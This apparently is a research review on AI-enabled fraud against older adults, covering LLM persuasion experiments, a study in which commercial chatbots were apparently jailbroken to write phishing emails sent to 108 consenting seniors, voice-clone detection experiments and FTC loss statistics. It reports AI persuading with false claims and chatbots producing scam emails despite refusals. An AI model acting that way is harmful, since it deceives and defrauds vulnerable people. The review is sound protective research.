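Hackenburg and colleagues also ran three experiments on political opinions, which help to explain why the AI was so persuasive. It beat ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

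An AI caller has to speak at roughly the pace of a person. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes, and few people would listen to the end. In half of the calls in the role-play experiment, the replies averaged more than 15 seconds, and one participant called the software "too wordy". An AI caller would therefore lose much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. It might keep some of that advantage, because it could still produce a relevant fact or a plausible excuse faster than most people.

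Another of their findings applies more directly to fraud. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

### Scam emails to older volunteers

The main experiment on older people used email. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters journalists to recruit 108 older volunteers. Some belonged to a large seniors' community in southern California and the others to a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour. Over a few days, each received one to three scam emails written by commercial chatbots. Anyone who clicked the link went straight to a page that explained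 the study.

Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one link. Heiding and Lermen describe them as "compromised", but a click is only the first step in a fraud, and no one gave away money or bank details. One of the 12, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam before his bank stopped the payment.

With 108 people, 11% is a rough estimate. The standard error, which measures how much the percentage would vary between samples of this size, is:

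**√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.111 × 0.889 ÷ 108) ≈ 0.030**

The 95% confidence interval for the 11% figure is 6.5% to 18.4%, using the Wilson method, which works better when the count is small. The interval accounts for chance, but not for differences between computer club members and older people in general, or for the volunteers' knowledge that a study of emails was under way. Heiding and Lermen think this knowledge made the volunteers more careful, in which case the 11% is too low.

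The choice of emails may have raised the 11% figure. According to *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, the Reuters report on the experiment, the journalists had the chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. A criminal could also select the most convincing emails, but the 11% does not describe a typical AI-written email. Five of the nine emails attracted clicks. The commercial models differed widely in how often they refused to write such emails, and the test was not designed to compare how deceptive each model's emails were.

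The 11% figure is also easy to misread as a rate per email. The volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or 4.5%. For comparison, Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters report, gives a rate of 5.8% for simulated phishing campaigns run by clients of the security company Proofpoint, which involved millions of test emails. Allowing for chance, the rate for the older volunteers could be from about 2.6% to 7.7%, so the two results are compatible. This is weak evidence that the volunteers were no easier to fool than the people in Proofpoint's data, since the emails and the recipients were different.

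Heiding and Lermen did not send the same emails to younger people, so their result cannot show that older people are more susceptible. Nor can it show that AI made the emails more effective, because they sent no human-written scam emails for comparison. AI may have helped, since LLM-written phishing emails often combine more persuasion techniques than human-written ones and contain fewer obvious mistakes, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on such emails. But in the experiment with personalised emails that the Senate Aging Committee cites, AI only matched human experts.

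Applying results from email experiments to phone calls is an even bigger leap. People can ignore an email, reread it or show it to a relative, but a caller demands an immediate answer. Older people who ignore suspicious emails may find it harder to hang up on a polite caller, or they may be better at it after decades of sales calls. We can't tell which from an email experiment.

### Do older people respond differently to AI calls?

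Figueiredo and colleagues compared age groups on AI-generated calls and found no statistically significant difference. The result is almost no evidence about older adults, because only two of the 240 participants were over 65. Another 34 were aged 51 to 65, a range that includes people both under and over 60.

The comparison is uncertain even for the ages it covers. A test across age groups gave a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A second analysis estimated that the odds of giving up the information (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) fell by about 1.3% with each year of age. The published figures imply a wide margin of error, so for two people 30 years apart, the older person's odds could be anywhere from 64% lower to 29% higher. Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that age has no substantial influence, but their data are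 compatible with the odds falling substantially or rising modestly with age.

The experiments differ in whom they tested, how they made contact and whether they had a human comparison.

| Experiment | Participants | Contact | Measure | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Researchers playing victims | Live AI voice | Scam completed: 36% of attempts | No |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 people aged 18 to 68, two of them over 65 | Live AI calls | Gave up invented information: 52% | No |
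| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100 US adults | Recordings or transcripts | Compliance: AI about equal to humans | Yes |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 people aged 18 to over 65 | Text chat for a week | Installed an app: 46% for AI, 18% for humans | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2,888 adults in the donation test | Text chat | Extra donation: 21.3p for AI, 6.6p for humans | Yes |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 seniors | Email | Clicked a link: 11% | No |

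None of these experiments tested live AI calls on a sizeable group of older people, and no other published trial seems to have done so. Claims that AI callers are especially effective against older adults therefore rest on indirect evidence, such as 12 Californians clicking on emails or how much younger people behaved on the phone.

Researchers have asked older people about AI impersonation without testing whether it deceives them. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over, who often relied on people they trusted to help them recognise scams. Focus groups can show how people expect to handle a fake call from a grandchild, but people may behave differently when they hear a crying voice on the phone.

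A trial with older people would be feasible. Researchers in Chicago have run a mock government impersonation scam on 644 people with an average age of 85.6, using letters, emails and a live human caller, according to Medical Xpress' *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (2023). A similar trial could randomly assign people to an AI or a human caller with the same story to test whether the AI is more convincing. Including a younger group could also test whether age makes a difference.

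## Can people tell a cloned voice from a real one, and does age matter?

In listening experiments, people judge voices from short recordings, without a story or a request for money. Listeners can still pick out many synthetic voices, but they do barely better than guessing with some recent clones. Older listeners do somewhat worse in several experiments, though few of these included many people over 60.

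### "Is it her?" and "is it real?"

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested two skills in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used ElevenLabs' instant cloning service to copy the voices of 220 US speakers, then recruited 604 listeners aged 18 to 77, with an average age of 35.

In the first task, 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

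In the second task, 300 other people heard examples of real and AI-generated voices, then listened to one clip at a time and said which kind each was. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones.

The first task is closer to a family emergency call. A grandmother who hears "it's me" wants to know whether the caller is Steve, and probably never asks herself whether the speech is synthetic. Before cloning, a matching voice was good evidence. Suppose she thinks at first that the caller is equally likely to be Steve or an impostor, and treat the three medians as probabilities. Once she hears a match, the chance that it really is Steve depends on the kind of impostor she might be facing:

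**a stranger with a similar voice: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.11) ≈ 90%**

**a clone of Steve's voice: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.83) ≈ 55%**

When a scammer uses a cloned voice, recognising the voice is almost no evidence of who is calling. The ability to tell a synthetic voice from a human one matters more when the caller poses as a bank, but it gives limited protection because real companies use synthetic voices too.

### Sensitivity and bias

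A person who calls every voice real scores 100% on real voices and 0% on clones. If half the clips are clones, that person's overall accuracy is 50%, the same as someone who guesses by coin toss gets on average. Neither can tell the voices apart, but a clone would fool the first person every time and the second about half the time.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from the habit of favouring one answer (bias). Let H be the share of real voices that a listener calls real, and F the share of clones that the listener calls real. Then:

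**sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))**

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the listener cannot tell clones from real voices. A negative c means the listener leans towards answering "real", and a positive c towards "fake". The listeners in this table are invented, and the first calls 99% of voices real rather than 100% because z has no finite value at 100%.

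| Invented listener | Calls real voices real (H) | Calls clones real (F) | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes nearly everything | 99% | 99% | 50% | 0 | −2.3 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Trusting, with a good ear | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Suspicious, with a good ear | 50% | 5% | 72.5% | 1.6 | +0.8 |

The last two listeners are equally good at telling cloned voices from real ones. The trusting one would accept half of all clones, while the suspicious one would accept only 5% but also reject half of the real callers. Reading a news story about voice cloning could move someone from the third row to the fourth without making them any better at telling the difference.

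The average scores in Barrington and colleagues' second task correspond to a d′ of about 0.7, with a slight lean towards "real".

### From older synthetic voices to recent clones

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, asked 529 people to judge English or Mandarin speech, using one female speaker in each language. Listeners who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They knew some clips were fake, and the researchers made the fakes with a method that was already old. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), a survey of more than 3,000 people, found that accuracy for audio never exceeded 60%.

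Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated an online game from 2021 with newer voices. The 1,768 players made about 35,500 judgments covering 138 synthesis systems. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in 2021, but accepted 64.1% of the real recordings as genuine, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of all speech.

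Players also became worse at telling real voices from fake ones. Their d′, the signal-detection measure of this ability, fell from 1.2 in 2021 to 0.9 in 2026, as calculated from the percentages. Greater suspicion alone would have led them to catch more fakes. The two games used different recordings, which may account for part of the drop. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial voice services, the kind a criminal could most easily buy, and their d′ for these was about 0.65.

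Listeners did worst in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of audio each and asked 50 people in the UK to tell the clones from recordings of the same speakers. Listeners called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. The average d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, not significantly different from zero. In a repeat with 50 more people it was 0.13. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, which may have made the real speakers sound less human.

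Another group of 50 listeners heard generic AI voices that did not copy a real person. They called only 41% of these human, compared with 81% of the real voices, and their d′ was 1.30. This suggests that a clone is harder to detect than a generic voice, which an AI caller might use to pose as a bank clerk. But generic voices can also pass as human. Bhatti and colleagues wrote "uh", "um" and short pauses into scam scripts and had human speakers and generic AI voices read them. Most listeners judged six of the eight AI clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI. Many said they had relied on pauses and filler words, which were the same in both versions.

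Practice helps a little at best. In Mai and colleagues' experiment, hearing five labelled fakes beforehand raised a combined score for accuracy and confidence by about four percentage points, and replaying clips did not help. Players in the 2026 game, who were told the right answer after every clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, though some of that gain may reflect weaker players quitting sooner. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make listeners better at identifying those voices.

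### Where the 51% figure comes from

AARP reported that people in a 2025 UK study detected AI-generated images and voice clones only 51% of the time, and that older adults did worse. AARP did not name the study, but the figures match *As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2025.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* reports an experiment in which 1,276 participants classified images, silent videos, audio clips and videos with sound as real or synthetic. They did this in online surveys designed to resemble a news feed, not over the phone. Average accuracy was 51.2% across all formats and 53.7% for audio alone, rising to 55.3% for audio in a language the participant knew. The researchers first posted their results in March 2024, so the synthetic clips are older than that.

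Participants correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items and 38.8% of the synthetic ones, which means they judged roughly three-fifths of all items to be real. "A coin toss" is also a poor description of their performance, since random guessing would have caught about half of the fakes.

The next table puts the five results on the same scale, d′. The value for Lavan and colleagues is the published average across listeners, and the others are calculated from the group percentages.

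| Study | Material | Called real items real | Called fakes real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | Older synthetic speech | 68% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 speech systems | 64% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Commercial clones | 67% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Commercial clones, first test | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| Cooke and colleagues | Images, audio and video | 65% | 61% | 0.1 |

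### Does age matter?

Cooke and colleagues found a significant decline in scores with age, steepest for audio and for videos with sound. Across all media, age explained about 4% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.04). If ages and scores both followed bell curves, the older of two randomly chosen participants would do worse about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if age made no difference.

Barrington and colleagues found no such decline with age. In their real-or-AI task, each extra 12 years of age changed the odds of a correct answer by somewhere between a 5% fall and a 5% rise. But the sample had an average age of 35 and a standard deviation of 12, so it can have included few people over 60. Results from the two versions of the online game also differ. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) reports that older players did worse in the first. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend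 in the second, but their age comparison stops at 49.

The studies designed to compare age groups do find a difference. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, middle-aged and older adults were less able than younger adults to identify AI speech. Because age usually weakens hearing for high-pitched sounds first, the researchers also tested speech with everything above 4 kHz removed. The age difference remained, which suggests that high-pitched hearing loss doesn't explain it. The difference was associated with a weaker ability to process prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The result is relevant to phone calls because an ordinary telephone line also cuts off most sound above about 4 kHz.

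A second comparison, *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, used real voices. It asked 42 people aged 19 to 35 and 32 people aged 65 to 83 whether the two clips in each pair came from the same speaker, which is the question that matters in a family emergency call. The older group was less able to distinguish matching from non-matching voices. Listeners of both ages were also more inclined to answer "same" when the speakers were young or female. Both results could make a grandparent more likely to mistake another voice for a granddaughter's, although the listeners were not judging their own relatives.

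Age differences can be much larger for pictures. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a sensitivity (d′) of 2.33 among people in their 20s and 0.87 among people in their 60s, with almost no response bias at any age. That gap can't be assumed to hold for voices, because judging them relies on hearing rather than sight.

Age probably makes people somewhat worse at detecting synthetic speech, but it is likely to matter most when the fake is mediocre. Lavan and colleagues' listeners had an average age of about 37 and reported no hearing problems, yet their d′ was 0.1, where 0 means no ability to tell real voices from fake ones. Older people could hardly do much worse. As clones improve, the age gap should shrink because younger people lose their advantage.

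The effect of hearing loss is less clear. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed 80 people short videos of politicians and newsreaders, some with a fake voice, a fake face or both. When only the voice was fake, the 15 people with mild to moderate hearing loss caught 90.0% of the fakes and the 31 hearing people caught 90.3%. But each person heard only two such clips, so the group with hearing loss caught 27 out of 30, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

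Participants with hearing loss accepted fewer genuine clips than hearing participants did, 71.1% compared with 88.8%. Combining the results for genuine and fake clips gives a d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, of about 1.8 for participants with hearing loss and 2.5 for hearing participants. The two groups did equally well on fakes partly because participants with hearing loss were more likely to call any clip fake. The results do not separate the effects of hearing loss from those of age, and participants could watch the speaker's lips, which a person on the phone cannot do.

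### A frightened parent on the phone

These experiments may be a poor guide to real calls. Their listeners hear strangers, often for only a few seconds, and have nothing at stake. A mother who gets a call in her daughter's voice has known that voice for decades, and she can ask questions and listen to the answers.

Knowing the voice might help a great deal. When Mai and colleagues played a fake next to a real recording of the same sentence, listeners picked out the fake 86% of the time, so a comparison is useful. But a mother who gets a scam call has only her memory of her daughter's voice, and the caller is saying things she has never heard her daughter say. In the one experiment here that used a voice listeners knew, *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), people correctly identified as fake only 37% of the clones of a familiar professor. The researchers had added noise,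 reverberation and other distortion, as on a poor phone line. The 37% covers only the clones, so listeners may have tended to accept noisy recordings as real, had trouble telling the professor's voice from a clone, or both. A professor's voice is also much less familiar than a daughter's.

Asking the caller open-ended questions might also help, as Barrington and colleagues suggest. In their follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted speech and 57% for scripted sentences. However, the only six clips that everyone judged correctly in the main experiment were real voices, five of them unscripted. Part of the benefit may therefore come from recognising real people, which does not help someone who is talking to a clone. Asking questions also keeps the victim on the line, which is what the scammer wants.

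Laboratory scores are often treated as a best case, on the grounds that fear and a bad line make detection worse. Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners gave the voice their full attention, while people on a real call may not. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is mixed. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) had 30 people judge real and cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task. The extra task did not generally reduce accuracy, and people did better when they watched related news footage at the same time. A simple memory task is much less stressful than believing that your child is in jail, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of fear.

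Fear could also make listeners more willing to believe a voice is real, even if it doesn't impair their ability to hear the difference. Every experiment that asks "real or fake?" alerts listeners to the possibility of a fake, whereas a sobbing relative makes them forget it. Victims of family emergency scams were accepting strangers as their grandchildren years before cloning was cheap, which suggests that people are strongly inclined to believe the caller in an emergency. If that is right, laboratory scores probably overstate how many clones people would catch on the phone. They may also overstate how much a criminal gains from using a clone, since some victims would have believed a stranger's own voice.

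Sharon Brightwell's case, as AARP tells it, fits both possibilities. (AARP gives her age as 69, the Senate Aging Committee as 82.) The caller said that she had broken her nose, an excuse scammers have long used to explain an odd-sounding voice. Brightwell was still certain afterwards: "That was her voice." Her 16-year-old grandson exposed the scam without listening to the caller, by opening a locator app that showed his mother was at work.

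## How many older adults lose money to phone fraud, and do they lose it more often than younger people?

About 123,000 people aged 60 or over told the FTC that they lost money to fraud of all kinds in 2025. Complaints to the FTC show how losses vary with age, the type of scam and how the scammer first made contact. They can't show whether a caller's voice was cloned, and the FTC's annual report on older consumers has no figures on AI, as Novak points out. In the United States, older adults report losing money a little less often than younger adults but lose far more when they do. This pattern doesn't hold in every country.

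### What the FTC counts

The FTC keeps complaints in its Consumer Sentinel Network database, which also receives reports from police forces, other agencies and the Better Business Bureau. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) warns that the reports are unverified and do not come from a survey. People choose whether to complain, and they can leave out details such as their age.

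*Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) traces the headline figure to those complaints. The database received more than 3 million fraud reports in 2025, about 46% of which gave the person's age. People aged 60 and over filed 469,597 of the reports that gave an age, or about a third. About 123,000 of their reports mentioned a loss, and the losses totaled just over $3 billion.

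That total excludes older people who did not give their age. The FTC's age figures also leave out complaints passed on by the FBI, which records ages in different bands. The FBI counted $7.7 billion in losses among people aged 60 and over in 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*.

*FTC Data Insights* (Fletcher, 2025), a presentation by an FTC analyst, gives the number of reports from older adults for 2020 to 2024. With Rijo's figure for 2025, these numbers show that complaints and dollar losses have grown at different rates.

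| Year | Fraud reports from older adults | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 334,000 | $0.6 billion |
| 2021 | 467,000 | $1.0 billion |
| 2022 | 386,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 2023 | 393,000 | $1.9 billion |
| 2024 | 421,000 | $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | 470,000 | $3.0 billion |

Reports rose by about 41% in five years, while the amount of money reported lost rose fivefold. Most of the growth came from very large losses. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) groups the reports that mentioned a loss by the amount lost.

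| Size of loss | Older adults reporting it in 2020 | In 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

The number of losses over $100,000 had reached 6,769 by 2025, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). These were only 6% of older adults' loss reports but 70% of the money lost, or $2.1 billion, which works out to about $310,000 each. The other 116,000 or so people lost an average of about $7,700 each. The median loss among all older adults who reported losing money was about $900.

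The $3 billion is therefore a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. Most of it comes from a few thousand very large losses, so a scam that catches very few people can account for most of the total.

### Do older people lose money less often?

In the FTC's 2024 data, 44% of fraud reports from people in their twenties mentioned a loss. The share was 29% for people in their sixties, 24% for those in their seventies and 21% for those aged 80 and over.

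These percentages depend as much on how many people report failed scams as on how often scams succeed, so they don't show the chance that a scam will succeed. An 82-year-old woman who hangs up on a fake Medicare official and reports the call to the FTC lowers her age group's percentage, while a student who ignores the same call and doesn't report it has no effect on his.

Counting loss reports per head of population avoids this problem. On that measure, older adults were 14% less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to report losing money in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*). In 2024, they also filed far more reports per head than younger adults about scams they had spotted in time. The FTC thinks older adults may be better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report scams that didn't work, or both.

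The 14% still depends on victims of different ages being equally likely to complain. If they aren't, the real comparison is:

**older adults' true rate ÷ younger adults' true rate = 0.86 × (share of younger victims who complain ÷ share of older victims who complain)**

Because so few victims of any age complain, small differences in complaint rates are enough to erase or reverse the FTC's result. If 5% of younger victims and 4.3% of older victims complain, the two groups lose money equally often. If 6% of younger victims and 4% of older victims complain, older adults lose money 29% more often than younger adults. If 4% of younger victims and 6% of older victims complain, older adults lose money 43% less often.

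The evidence is mixed on whether older adults are more likely than younger people to report fraud. Older adults file many reports in which they lost no money, which suggests they report readily. But Grosz and Raval found in *Hassle Costs and Consumer Voice* (2024) that when the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, the number of reports from older adults rose more than that of any other age group. The old website may have discouraged older victims from reporting, or more of them may have been leaving out their age. The complaint data are therefore decent evidence that older Americans don't lose money much more often than younger ones, but weak evidence that they lose it less often.

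Complaints to Fraud.org, a much smaller US service, show a similar balance. According to its *New Report*, people aged 65 and over made 22% of the 2025 complaints, and people aged 26 to 35, who rose from fifth to second among the age groups in a year, made 21%. The older group is much larger, so the younger group complains more often per person.

### Why the losses are larger

It is much clearer that older victims tend to lose more money. In 2024 the median reported loss was $417 for people in their twenties, $1,000 for people in their seventies and $1,650 for people aged 80 and over. In 2025 the median for the oldest group rose to $2,000, while the median for everyone aged 60 and over stayed at about $900.

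Part of the gap comes from the kinds of scam that reach each age group. Younger adults are more likely to lose money to online shopping fraud, where the median loss across all ages was $130 in 2024, compared with $800 for impostor scams. A young person who pays for trainers that never arrive and an older person who pays a fake Microsoft technician both count as fraud victims, but the older person typically loses more.

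The type of scam can't be the whole explanation, because older people also lose more within a single type. AARP reported median investment scam losses of $20,000 for people in their seventies and $1,551 for people in their twenties. The simplest reason is that older people have more to lose. According to Novak, baby boomers, now aged about 62 to 80, hold about 51% of US household wealth, compared with 11% for millennials.

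Relatives, carers or other third parties filed about 16% of the 2024 reports concerning people aged 80 and over, compared with about 2% to 6% for people aged 20 to 79. In the oldest group, the median loss in third-party reports was $6,000, against $1,650 across all reports. Relatives may step in only when a loss is serious, or may find out only when the money runs short. Either way, the oldest group's median includes large losses that nobody would have reported for a younger person, and it probably misses many small ones.

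The gap between older and younger adults widens for the biggest losses. People aged 60 and over reported losses above $100,000 at more than double the per-capita rate of younger adults in 2025, according to Almazora. The FTC found that in 2024 they were three times as likely as younger adults to report a loss that large to a scammer posing as a business or government agency. Most of these scams depend on a phone call.

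### Which scams, and which ones start with a call?

Older adults reported losing more to investment scams than to any other type in 2025, at $1.06 billion, up 42% from the year before. Government impersonation came next at $448 million, up 20%, followed by business impersonation at $422 million and romance scams at $384 million. These four types made up more than three-quarters of the total.

The scams that take the most money are not always the ones that catch older people more often than younger people. In 2024 older adults were much less likely than younger adults to report losing money to an investment scam, although their losses to investment scams were larger than their losses to anything else. They stood out in other types:

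| Type of scam | Older adults' chance of reporting a loss, relative to younger adults, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tech support | 5 times | 4.2 times |
| Prize, sweepstakes or lottery | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Romance | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

The ratio for government impersonation was about 1.4 in 2024. The table adjusts for the size of each age group. The FTC's phrase "324% more likely" means a ratio of 4.2, though readers can easily mistake it for 3.24.

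The tech support ratio is large, but these scams made up a fairly small share of the losses older adults reported in 2024, at $159 million or about 7%.

Victims of investment scams often said that scammers had approached them on social media and steered them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Most investment scam losses did not start with a phone call. Older adults lost $750 million in 2025 to scams that began on social media, more than for any other type of first contact and about 12 times the 2020 figure. Losses in reports that listed a phone call as the first contact were lower, so they made up at most a quarter of the $3 billion.

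The FTC's count of phone fraud understates the role of the telephone because it includes only cases in which the scammer first reached the victim with a call. A fake virus alert that tells someone to ring "Microsoft" counts as an online pop-up, even if the victim then spends three hours on the phone. Many reports also can't be classified, since only 58% of fraud reports from all age groups named a contact method in 2024.

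Older adults typically lose more to fraud that begins with a phone call than to fraud that begins on social media. Their median loss to phone fraud was $2,210 in 2024 and $3,000 in 2025, compared with $650 and $599 for fraud that began on social media. Of older adults' 2024 reports of losing money to fraud that began with a call, 40% concerned business impersonation, 23% government impersonation, and 15% prizes, sweepstakes or lotteries.

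Unlike younger people, those aged 80 and over filed far more loss reports in 2024 about phone calls than about any other kind of contact, and lost far more money that way. Social media was a distant second. A 65-year-old may be in more danger from a fake trading platform advertised on Facebook than from the phone, which is still the greater danger for an 85-year-old.

In 2024, about 19% of the 284,659 reports about phone calls from people of all ages mentioned a loss, compared with about 70% of the reports about social media. People tend to notice a suspicious call and may complain about it even if they lost nothing, while hardly anyone reports a fake advertisement they scrolled past, so the lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that phone scams fail more often.

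### How much goes unreported?

The figures so far leave out people who never complained. Including them, the FTC estimates that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, and between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The low and high estimates for each year use the same complaints and differ only in one assumption about people who lose $10,000 or more.

The method divides reported losses by the share of victims who report:

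**estimated losses = reported losses ÷ reporting rate**

The reporting rates come from *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2020), which checked the records of people affected by nine frauds that the FTC had prosecuted against the complaint database. It found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a larger average loss. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used several FTC surveys and found a similar rate, with 4.8% of victims having complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

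For the high estimate, the FTC applied Raval's two rates to all losses reported in 2024, by people of every age:

**losses under $1,000: $154 million ÷ 0.02 ≈ $7.7 billion**

**losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $188 billion**

The sum is about $196 billion. Older adults' share of it, about 42%, is $81.5 billion.

The second line is the weak point because none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported in 2024. The FTC had to apply a reporting rate measured on victims of smaller frauds to people with much larger losses. These people might be much more likely to go to the authorities because they are desperate to recover the money, or they might be too ashamed to tell anyone.

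For the low estimate, the FTC assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained, and kept Raval's rates for everyone else. It also used older adults' share of the losses in each band:

| Size of loss | Reported, all ages | Reporting rate assumed | Estimated, all ages | Older adults' share | Older adults' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 2.0% | $7.7 billion | 22% | $1.7 billion |
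| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6.7% | $11.8 billion | 28% | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 100% | $11.8 billion | 43% | $5.1 billion |

The last column adds up to $10.1 billion. If Raval's rates are right for the smaller losses, the low estimate is almost certainly too low, because some people who lose $10,000 surely tell no one.

It is more useful to see how the answer moves between the two ends. Using the figures in the table, with r as the share of people losing $10,000 or more who complain:

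**older adults' losses ≈ $5.0 billion + ($5.1 billion ÷ r)**

| Share of large losses reported (r) | Estimated losses of older adults, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion |
| 50% | $15 billion |
| 25% | $25 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion |
| 6.7% | $81 billion |

If one in four people who lost $10,000 or more complained, actual losses were about $25 billion, less than a third of the figure usually quoted in headlines. The FTC's data don't show what share complained. A study like Raval's of people who lost very large sums to fraud would narrow the range of estimates more than any number of additional complaints.

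The true figure could also be higher than $81.5 billion, because the people who lose the most may be the least likely to complain. The FTC also had to assume that people who left out their age were like those who gave it, but older people may leave it out more often.

Both estimates cover all fraud, not just phone fraud, but the complaints allow a rough estimate of how many older adults lose money to phone fraud. In 2024, about 54,000 people of all ages reported losing money to fraud that began with a call (19% of 284,659). At Anderson's reporting rate of 4.8%, that implies about 1.1 million victims. If a third of them were older adults, which is a guess based on their share of all fraud reports that give an age, phone fraud had nearly 400,000 older victims. Scaling up for the reports that named no contact method raises the estimate to about 650,000.

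An estimated 0.5% to 0.8% of the roughly 80 million Americans aged 60 and over lose money to phone fraud each year, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. This is still a better estimate than 123,000, which covers every kind of fraud but only the people who complained.

### What surveys find

Surveys can include victims who never filed a complaint, because interviewers ask a sample of people whether they have lost money. The results depend heavily on what the interviewers count as fraud.

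The FTC's survey for 2017 estimated that about 16% of US adults, or 40 million people, had been victims in a year of at least one fraud on a broad list that included worthless weight-loss products. The median loss was $100, and three-quarters of victims lost $250 or less. These figures mainly describe everyday fraud, and large losses, such as a retired couple handing $60,000 to a courier, barely affect them.

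The most useful figure for older people comes from *Prevalence of Financial Fraud and Scams Among Older Adults in the United States* (Burnes and colleagues, 2017), which combined the results of 12 earlier studies and estimated that about 5.4% of older people were victims of fraud in a year, roughly one in 18. Studies that asked about a series of specific scams found a rate of 7.1%, compared with 3.6% in studies that asked one general question. People who have forgotten an incident, or don't think of it as fraud, may recognise it when an interviewer describes it.

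The complaint data lead to a similar number. If the 123,000 older adults who reported losses in 2025 are the 46% who gave their age, about 267,000 older adults reported losses in all. At a reporting rate of 4.8%, that makes about 5.6 million victims, or 7% of older Americans. The years and definitions differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that Anderson's reporting rate is roughly right for ordinary losses. It doesn't show how often people report very large ones.

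Burnes and colleagues covered only people who lived at home and had no serious cognitive impairment, so their estimate leaves out people with dementia and people in care homes, who may be at greater risk. Surveys like these also rarely separate phone fraud from other kinds of fraud.

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask a large random sample of people about their experience of crime, whether or not they told the police. People aged 75 and over have generally been less likely than middle-aged adults to say they were victims of fraud, which fits the FTC's finding. According to the survey, victims report fewer than one fraud in seven to the authorities.

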